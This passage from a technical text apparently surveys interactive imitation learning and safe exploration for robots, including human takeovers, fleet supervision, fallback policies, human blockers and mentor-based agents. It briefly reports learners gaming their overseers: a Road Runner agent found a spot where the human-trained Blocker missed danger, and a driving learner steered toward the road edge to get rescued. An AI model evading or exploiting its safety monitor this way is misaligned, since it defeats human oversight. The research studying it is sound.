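These comparisons count labels but not the time the person spent watching every run to decide when to take over. A program can learn from those decisions. Kelly's learner was an ensemble, a group of networks that each propose an action. The researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. When the finished policy started from states above the threshold, it had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as when it started below it, and 20 times as many road departures. A robot could use such a signal to ask for help, so the person would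 no longer have to watch all the time.

### Letting the robot ask

Zhang and Cho (2016) proposed an early rule of this kind, called SafeDAgger, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A separate classifier predicts from the current camera image whether the learner's steering would differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert drives, and those states enter the dataset. The threshold was a squared difference of 0.0025, or a gap of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1.

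Zhang and Cho tested the rule in a driving simulator with a program as the expert. After the initial cloning, the classifier handed over control for 7.11% of the time on empty test tracks and 10.81% in traffic, and this share fell in later rounds. After three rounds, the learner drove perfectly without help, while standard DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples. Because a real driver can't take over instantly, they also trained a classifier to predict the gap one second ahead, with similar results.

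A large difference between two actions is not always dangerous. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that a gripper moving through empty space can take many paths, but a small error matters when it is about to grasp something. Their method therefore uses two signals. *Novelty* is the disagreement among an ensemble of policies. *Risk* is an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail:

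risk(s) = 1 − (estimated discounted probability of reaching the goal from s)

The robot asks for help if either signal exceeds its threshold. The user chooses what share of steps may trigger a request, such as 1%, and the method sets each threshold so that this share of the states visited so far lies above it.

The rule for returning control to the learner also matters. SafeDAgger returns it as soon as the predicted difference between the learner's and expert's actions falls below the threshold, so control can switch back and forth. LazyDAgger waits until the actual difference falls below a lower threshold. ThriftyDAgger, a later method by some of the same researchers, also waits for the risk to fall below the median for the states visited so far.

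To compare these rules, Hoque's team had a person teach a simulated arm to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. The interactive methods started with 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps, while cloning received 45 demonstrations. The table shows the number of human actions, including those in the demonstrations, and how often the final policy succeeded without help.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Successes in 100 tests |
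|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | None | 4,004 | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 4,227 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 3,683 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 4,392 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 6,840 | 73 |

LazyDAgger provides the clearest evidence for interaction, because it doubled cloning's success with 8% fewer human actions. In a second task, block stacking, it succeeded in 40 of 100 trials with 2,940 human actions, while cloning succeeded in 5 with 3,532. ThriftyDAgger did best on the ring task, but it used 56% more human actions than HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. In block stacking, it again used more actions than HG-DAgger and did slightly worse.

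### Equal actions are not equal time

A person using HG-DAgger on the ring task supplied 1,705 actions during training but had to watch all 10,000 steps to know when to supply them. Including the initial demonstrations, the person attended to 12,687 steps, more than three times as many as for cloning. In that many steps, the person could have given about 140 demonstrations for cloning instead of 45. Hoque's team did not test cloning with that many demonstrations, so HG-DAgger's lead could be smaller, or disappear, at equal human time. Steps are only a rough measure of time, because the simulator paused until the person pressed a key.

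Laskey's team matched the number of runs, Kelly's team matched the number of labels, and Hoque's team roughly matched the number of actions. None of them gave the demonstrators and the correctors the same number of minutes. A comparison with equal time would be the most useful one for someone deciding how to use an expert's time.

A separate study by Hoque and colleagues did record time in minutes, although it compared only interactive methods. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With the methods in which the robot asks for help, they played a card-matching game until a chime signalled that a robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play the game. Each person used every method for 350 steps, in random order. The table shows averages per person.

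| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found | Seconds driving | Session in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game | 533 | 793 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 | 613 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 | 610 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 | 626 |

HG-DAgger required people's attention for the whole session, while ThriftyDAgger left them free for about four minutes. Per minute of attention, people and robots together placed about 1.5 rings with ThriftyDAgger and 0.4 with HG-DAgger. This difference is exaggerated because HG-DAgger's session was longer, partly because the computer had to draw all three robots at once. Each action took about two seconds of driving with ThriftyDAgger and four seconds of attention with HG-DAgger, so the expert burden C in Li and Zhang's formula depends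 heavily on whether the person or the robot does the monitoring.

Interruptions have a cost of their own. Hoque's team describe the burden on the person as

burden = takeovers × (L + actions per takeover)

where L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps. If L is 10, SafeDAgger's burden is about 455 steps and ThriftyDAgger's about 258. Without switching costs, the figures would be 234 and 179. The formula counts no time for watching, so it makes HG-DAgger look better than it was for the participants.

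Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and SafeDAgger's repeated requests for help in very similar states annoyed them.

This study measured how well people and robots worked together during a session, and the researchers did not compare policies trained on the participants' corrections. They did train policies on a real surgical robot that had to guide a cable around four pegs. The cloned policy succeeded in none of its 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and ThriftyDAgger's in 12. The interactive methods each used about 1,700 human actions, while cloning used only the 1,381 from the initial demonstrations.

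### One supervisor for many robots

A fleet makes better use of each correction, because every robot runs the same policy and can learn from a rescue that only one of them needed. The difficulty is that several robots may need help at once. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide a few people among many robots. At each step, their method works as follows:

1. Give every robot a priority score.
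2. Leave a person with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if the robot still has high priority.
3. Send anyone who is free to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
4. Send nobody to a robot with a score of 0, even if people are free.

The minimum time prevents people from switching constantly between robots. The team's recommended scoring rule puts stuck robots first, for example those that have fallen over and need someone to reset them. It then prioritizes robots that are uncertain what to do, followed by those likely to get stuck soon. At the start of training, however, stuck robots have to wait, because a weak policy would soon get stuck again and people can help more by driving a few robots to produce training data.

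The team measures success by the return on human effort:

return = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + steps of human help)

Suppose five people supervise 100 robots, which earn a total reward of 20,000 with 999 steps of help. The return is 0.05 × 20,000 / 1,000 = 1. With the same reward and half the help, the return would be about 2.

With 100 simulated robots, the recommended rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, which included having robots learn only from advance demonstrations and receive human help only when stuck. In a test of the approach on real robots, four arms pushed blocks while two people assisted over the internet.

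The figure of 8.8 is the best case, and the measure is generous in one respect. Its denominator includes resets, which *Physical AI* also lists among the burdens of training real robots, but it leaves out the time people spend waiting for a request. A person on call all day who helps for ten minutes adds only ten minutes to the total. Leaving out waiting time is reasonable if people can do other work in the meantime, as in the card game, but not if they have to sit ready at the controls.

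### Recording recoveries in advance

Cloning fails at position 2 on the toy road because the expert never goes there. One remedy is to push the expert off course during the demonstration. In Laskey, Lee and colleagues' *DART* (2017), a program does this by adding random noise to the controls while a person drives. The person has to steer back, so the recordings include recoveries. Because the person is driving throughout, they can feel the effect of each correction.

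The noise should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. If there is too little, the recordings contain few recoveries, and if there is too much, they contain recoveries from situations that the learner will never reach. DART adjusts it in rounds:

1. Record some demonstrations with an initial level of noise.
2. Train a policy on everything recorded so far.
3. Measure how the policy's actions differ from the person's in the recorded states.
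4. Shape the noise like these differences, scale it to the error expected of the final policy, and record more demonstrations.

If the actions are lists of numbers, such as steering and speed, the noise has the covariance matrix

Σ = (α / H) · D / tr(D)

Here D is the average of d·dᵀ, where d is the difference between the policy's action and the person's. The trace tr(D) is the average total squared difference per step, and α is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run of H steps. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.03 for steering and 0.01 for speed, which makes a total of 0.04, and the designer expects the final policy's total to be 0.02 per step. DART then halves both numbers and adds noise with a variance of 0.015 to the steering and 0.005 to the speed.

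In simulation with a program as the expert, DART matched DAgger on walking tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, it took as little as a third of DAgger's computation time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during training, whereas the half-trained policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. Four people then used DART to teach a real robot to reach an object in a cluttered space. The resulting policies performed 62% better on average than those trained by ordinary behavior cloning.

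With DART, the person answers no questions about the learner's behaviour but must still come back for each round, because the noise depends on the latest policy. A designer who fixed the noise in advance could collect all the data in one session, but might choose the wrong level. The theory assumes that the noise doesn't change how the person drives, which Laskey and colleagues admit may be false. They expect no gain from DART if the learner can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data.

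Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, collect ordinary takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, and add the noise to the recordings afterwards, so the person does not have to introduce it. Their method uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions.

The program first compares the policy's predicted movements with the expert's along each recorded takeover to estimate the shape of the noise. The size of the noise depends on how far the policy would drift if it acted alone. A free run can quickly go somewhere quite different, such as round the other side of an obstacle, where the distance from the expert's path means little. The program therefore simulates runs that blend the expert's movements with the policy's. It partly scrambles the expert's next movement and has the policy refine it, so more scrambling gives the policy more influence. It estimates the drift at full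 influence from runs at 13 levels of influence. Finally, it shifts recorded states by noise of this size and shape, computes a smooth path from each shifted state back to the expert's path, and trains the policy on these paths too.

Wang and Kantor tested the method on a flat three-jointed arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. The cloned policy succeeded 68.0% of the time. One round of takeovers raised this to 79.9% and five rounds to 87.3%. With the added noise, the success rate was 82.0% after one round and 89.3% after five. Averaged over all five rounds, the noise raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, about the same as the best of several fixed noise levels, chosen afterwards.

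On this task, the takeovers contributed much more than the noise. In a realistic 3D simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, the noise contributed more. One round of takeovers left success at about 57%, almost the same as cloning, while the added noise raised it to 68.8%. Most failures there were collisions within the first second, so the takeovers covered few of them. These averages come from only three repetitions and vary considerably.

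Neither experiment shows that noise can replace takeovers, because Wang and Kantor added noise only to takeovers and did not test it on the initial demonstrations alone. The expert was a planning program that intervened when the arm neared a collision or stalled. The method needs a simple way to return to the recorded path from a nearby state, which is easy to compute for an arm that only has to reach something but would be harder if the robot had dropped a cup and had to decide what to do next.

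Other recent systems try to improve the takeover itself. Wang and Kantor describe control devices that follow the real robot's movements and transmit its forces to the person's hands. The person can nudge the robot instead of taking full control, so the corrections stay close to what the robot was already doing. The person also feels the effect of each nudge, which the students labelling videos could not. However, holding on and adapting to the robot takes a lot of effort.

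### Learning from the decision to intervene

All the methods so far copy what the person does after taking over, so if the person is clumsy, the robot learns to be clumsy too. But people can often recognise a mistake that they couldn't correct well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the person's decision to take over as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. The robot learns to behave so that the person has no reason to intervene, using all its data, including initial demonstrations, takeovers and its own practice.

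Luo's team give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A robot that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. With RLIF, the penalty for a takeover also counts against the earlier actions that led to it, so the robot learns to avoid the situation. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an action that makes a takeover certain three steps later has a value of −0.9², or −0.81, because the penalty falls on the step just before the takeover.

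The guarantee allows for experts who judge driving better than they drive. In the model, the expert judges actions by the value function of a reference policy, which may be much better than their own driving. They usually intervene if their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ. Suppose the best possible value is 100, the reference policy reaches 95 and the expert's own driving reaches 40. The loss is then at most 60 for DAgger and 5 for RLIF, plus a term that grows with δ in both cases.

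In simulation, Luo's team varied how well the expert performed. When the task was to turn a pen with a robotic hand, RLIF scored 88 and HG-DAgger 73 with an expert that scored about 90% of the optimum. With an expert at about 10%, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger 29. On a hopping task with an expert at about 15%, RLIF scored 108, slightly above the reference score of 100, and HG-DAgger scored 25.

These weak experts still had good judgement about when to intervene, because a separate and much better value function determined the timing. When takeovers were random instead, RLIF's average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35. Its performance also declined as the value function became less accurate. The simulations therefore support using RLIF with people who can recognise good performance but can't produce it, and not with people who know little about the task.

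Two tests used a real robot arm and a human operator. In the first, the robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, computation and pauses. In the second, it learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. The method suits the cloth task well because a person can see at a glance how well a cloth is unfolded, but it is hard to write a program that scores this.

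RLIF requires less skill from the person, but not less attention. Attention may matter more than in HG-DAgger, which learns nothing from the stretches without a takeover. RLIF gives every step in those stretches a reward of 0, the highest possible, so if the person isn't watching when the robot makes a mistake, the robot learns that the mistake was acceptable.

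## Safety during learning: a stored fallback policy or a supervisor on watch

In the studies of takeovers, people stepped in mainly to make the learner more skilful. A supervisor can look away for a moment with little harm if the learner can try again, as a robot can after crumpling a cloth. But when some mistakes are permanent, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, something also has to stop the learner before it makes the first one. With offline access, a policy stored in advance does this, while with interactive access a person watches the learner or answers its questions.

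*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice between two actions to show why trial and error isn't enough. One action leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward. A learner with no prior knowledge can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice after trying one.

### A fallback policy with a safety budget

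SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl, As and colleagues proposed in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), lets a learner improve by trial and error while a cautious *prior policy* stands ready to take over. The prior policy comes from limited recordings or from a simulator that doesn't quite match reality. It has to be safe but need not perform well. The designer scores harm separately from reward, as a *cost*, and sets a budget d for the expected discounted cost of a run. At each step t, the learner may carry out its action a in state s only if

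(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the learner takes this one action and the prior policy acts from then on. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the budget is 2, and the car has a discounted cost of 0.8 after five steps. If the estimate for the learner's next action is 1.5, the total is 0.8 + 0.59 · 1.5, or about 1.69, which is under the budget, so the learner may take the action. If the estimate is 2.5, the total is about 2.28, which is over the budget, so the prior policy takes over.

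SOOPER learns a model of how the car moves and makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step. The prior policy therefore takes over sooner in unfamiliar states. The penalty shrinks as data accumulates, so the learner can try actions that the rule used to block.

The learner practices mostly inside this model. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The learner therefore gains by avoiding the fallback only where it can safely do better alone. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will give it more options. Wendl's team proves that the learner's average shortfall from the best safe policy approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

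They also prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training run. They assume that random disturbances are independent and Gaussian, that the designer knows limits on how steep and how complicated the dynamics can be, and that the true dynamics always lie within the learner's range of plausible models. Most importantly, they assume that the prior policy meets the budget under every model that was plausible at the start.

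A budget for expected cost is weaker than a ban. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, a budget of 0.01 allows roughly one run in a hundred to end in a crash. Discounting weakens the budget further, because with γ = 0.9 a crash at step 100 adds less than 0.00003 to the total. A designer worried about permanent harm would need a tiny budget and a γ very close to 1. Each run also begins with a reset, which isn't possible once a real car is wrecked. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with constraints that hold with high probability in particular states.

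The experiments measured uncertainty by how much an ensemble of neural networks disagreed. In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy under one set of physics and then let the learner continue under another. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five, and its final reward was similar to or higher than that of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the budget when the prior policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps, and in a task where the learner had only camera images. These safety results are averages, usually over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

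The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator, and training continued on the real car at 60 control steps per second. In five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout.

### Learning from fixed data when to stop

SOOPER needs a fallback policy that works wherever the learner might go. If none exists, the learner can at least stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a car trained only on dry roads that encounters a blizzard. A behaviour clone might attempt a normal turn and crash, while a *selective policy* would pull over.

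Their learner receives ordinary expert recordings from the old conditions. From the new conditions it receives only the states that the expert passed through, without the actions, much as dashcam footage shows a road but not the steering. The method, SeqRejectron, works as follows for deterministic policies:

1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with the labelled recordings, and choose one of them to drive.
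2. Use the unlabelled runs to select a small set of other surviving candidates as *validators*.
3. While driving, compare the driver's action with those of all the validators, and stop at the first disagreement.

Suppose gusts on the toy road become strong enough to push a car straight from position 0 to position 2. The old recordings don't show which way to steer there, so some surviving candidates steer left and others steer right. If the driver and validators include at least one of each, they disagree, so the car stops at position 2.

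A small set of validators is enough. If eleven surviving candidates are drawn at random, and one is called the challenger and the other ten the validators, then by symmetry the challenger is the first to disagree with the driver, ahead of all ten validators, at most one time in eleven. A result from game theory shows that there is a way to draw sets of ten validators so that the same limit holds whichever surviving candidate is the challenger, including the expert's own policy. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run.

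Goel and colleagues prove that the policy rarely stops under the old conditions and that, under the new ones, it loses little compared with the expert before it stops. If the total cost per run is at most 1, keeping both the chance of stopping and this loss within ε takes on the order of log|Π|/ε² labelled runs and as many unlabelled ones. On the toy road with ε = 0.1, this is about 770 of each, leaving out constants. Ordinary cloning needs only about 77 labelled runs when conditions don't change.

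The guarantee excludes costs after the car stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe. It also doesn't limit how often the policy stops under the new conditions, so the car could stop in every run. The footage must come from a competent driver who has already driven through a blizzard.

### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person check a learner's actions in an Atari game before they took effect. The person either allowed an action or replaced it with a safe one, in which case the learner also received a penalty. Two of the researchers filled this role for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate their decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

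Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the team chose certain events to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with it. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

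Road Runner was harder partly because getting past the Blocker could raise the learner's score. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the learner learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

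Penalties did not keep the learner safe once blocking stopped. In Pong, a person blocked every catastrophe during the initial phase, and after that one learner received a large penalty for each catastrophe it caused. It never stopped causing them entirely, probably because a network forgets what it no longer experiences. In one learner that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

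Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the human time needed was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The ratio of 166 observations per attempted catastrophe was low because an untrained learner often attempts catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempt. If the learner had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A safer learner can therefore take far more human time to supervise if the goal is to train a replacement for the supervisor.

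Harder games would also take longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room where it could fall off a ledge, so a person would have to watch for at least a year. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per observation, watching would take about two and a half years without a break. Saunders and colleagues suggest having learners seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them, or calling the person only when the learner is near dangerous or unfamiliar states. *UniIntervene++* (2026) also aims to relieve the person of constant monitoring. It trains a separate program alongside the robot's policy to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over if the program fails.

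### A trained policy as guardian

The Blocker had to learn from a person what counts as dangerous. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a *guardian* that already drives well. In the main experiments, the guardian was a policy trained from rewards in the same simulator, so these experiments test a stored policy and not a human supervisor. In the paper's method, EGPO, the guardian takes over whenever it assigns the learner's action a probability below a threshold η.

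A learner can exploit such a guardian by getting itself rescued, because it still receives rewards while the guardian drives. Without a limit on interventions, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed no test drives alone. EGPO therefore penalises interventions, and increases the penalty when there are too many per run.

The table shows results on 50 road layouts that did not appear in training, where the learners drove without a guardian. SAC-Lagrangian is a standard reinforcement learning method with a penalty for exceeding a collision limit.

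| Policy | Collisions per drive | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 1.26 | 86% |
| EGPO | 0.56 | 85% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.21 | 65% |
| DAgger | 0.67 | 66% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.13 | 57% |

The cloned policy had the fewest collisions but averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO. EGPO trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, with almost no collisions. This collision count excludes any crashes the guardian caused during its own training. With weaker guardians, which completed only 60% or 30% of their drives, the learner crashed more in training and performed worse afterwards. Replacing the guardian's judgement with hand-written rules about distance to other cars and the road edge reduced EGPO's completed drives to 57%.

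Peng's team also prove a limit on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training:

ε/(1−γ) · ( 1 + 1/η + γK/(1−γ) )

Here ε is the highest chance, in any state, that the guardian's own action is unsafe, and K is the size of the largest set of actions it accepts. On the toy road, let ε be one in a million, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 2. The limit is then 0.0001 · 219, or about 0.022, compared with 0.0001 if the guardian did all the driving. Letting the learner drive can therefore add a lot of risk even under a very good guardian. The proof assumes that the learner's probability for an action is at most 1. This holds for three steering choices, but a probability density over steering angles can exceed 1, so the result doesn't strictly cover the simulator.

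In a small additional trial, a person acted as guardian on a single map. The learner completed 90% of its test drives after 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of driving, with a total training cost of 6.14. SAC-Lagrangian needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a training cost of 452.5. A policy cloned from 15,000 steps of the person's driving completed no drives. The trial supports human supervision as a way to learn quickly and with few crashes, but the person failed to prevent about six collisions.

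### Handing the decision to a mentor

A supervisor who blocks actions has to recognise danger in the learner's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may fail to do so even if they would never cause the same disaster themselves. In their proofs the person doesn't judge the agent's plan. When the agent is unsure it hands over the decision, and a *mentor* chooses the action. The agent holds many possible models of the world, each with a probability, and proceeds as follows at each step:

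1. Take the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a level β, such as 0.95.
2. Find the plan with the best worst case across these models.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to current beliefs, and calculate how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor would beat the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise follow the plan.

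The cautious planning is similar to how the maxmin policy avoids unseen features, but here the agent can ask someone to show that an unfamiliar action is worthwhile.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably won't be the first to cause an unprecedented event, such as driving into a ditch. One of its models matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as the event hasn't happened, both make the same predictions, so no observation can favour the truth over this gloomy model. If β is high enough, the gloomy model always remains under consideration, and every plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor. The chance that it ever causes the event first is at most

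(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the gloomy model. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The designer doesn't have to describe the event in advance, although it must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

The probability of asking the mentor falls to zero because the agent asks only when the mentor might do much better. Each time the mentor acts, the agent learns what the mentor does and what happens next. Eventually the agent's own plan is worth at least as much as the mentor's policy, so it rarely has reason to ask. The theorem doesn't show how quickly this happens, and the full calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

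*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a similar result for an agent that only imitates. The agent deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if it assigns 70% to steering left and 20% to holding straight, it asks 10% of the time. Events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control then have a limited probability under the imitator too, even without resets, and the agent soon asks less often.

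### How often the agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the world models with an assumption about similar states, called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from one state in another changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the states.

This assumption alone is not enough. They prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their example divides a line of states into many short sections, each with its own correct action. Knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent in the next, so it either asks in nearly every section or keeps guessing. To avoid this, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a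 known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless.

The version of the algorithm in the 2025 paper combines two kinds of question:

1. Let a weighted vote of candidate policies suggest an action.
2. Find the nearest earlier state in which the agent had asked for help and the mentor had chosen this action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
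4. Otherwise take the suggested action, but still ask at random now and then to update the weights.

The random questions keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the harm that each one can do. For T steps and states described by n numbers, the threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of wrong actions grows on the order of T^(1/(2n+2)), so the total added risk, compared with the mentor, is on the order of

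T^(1/(2n+2)) · T^(−1/(n+1)) = T^(−1/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic terms. It falls to zero as T grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks falls at the same rate, because the states it has already asked about gradually cover the space.

With one number per state, this share drops to 1% after about 100 million steps. With ten numbers, it takes about 10⁴⁴ steps, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that initial recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their 2025 paper also extends the result to worlds where actions have permanent consequences and the agent must earn reward without resets. The agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor approaches zero.

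The mentor in these proofs need not be optimal, but the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a reckless one offers little protection. The mentor must follow a fixed policy and answer every question before the agent acts. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar.

### When the fallback or the supervisor fails

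A fallback policy is most dangerous when neither it nor the learner's models allow for a change in conditions. Suppose the fallback policy learned to brake on dry roads, and every model that seemed plausible at the start assumes normal grip. On ice, the estimated risk may stay low until the car is already sliding, and the fallback policy then brakes as it would on a dry road. Every car with the same software is likely to fail at the same icy bend. A larger allowance for uncertainty would make the fallback policy take over sooner, but that doesn't help if the policy responds wrongly. Stopping the car avoids the need for a good response, except where stopping is itself dangerous, such as on a level crossing.

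A person may recognise the ice, but perhaps too late. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds for each observation, and the remote-controlled car in the SOOPER test takes six control steps in that time. At the pace of the Pong session, the car would take 48 steps per observation. A computer game can be slowed down to solve this problem, but a real car can't be slowed down in the same way when it skids.

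Supervisors also make inconsistent mistakes, and they make more of them as they tire. A supervisor who misses one dangerous action in a hundred will let about one through in a session with 120 attempts, like the one in Pong. Their mistakes can also persist after they leave, because a classifier learns from their decisions. This is why the 20 minutes of corrections in Road Runner made a large difference.

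The mentor proofs do not cover the case where nobody answers. Where waiting is harmless, Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking a suspicious action and letting a person judge it later. A moving car needs a fallback in the meantime, such as a stored policy that slows it down and pulls it over. That policy would have to be safe only until the person responds, which is easier to ensure than safety for the whole journey.
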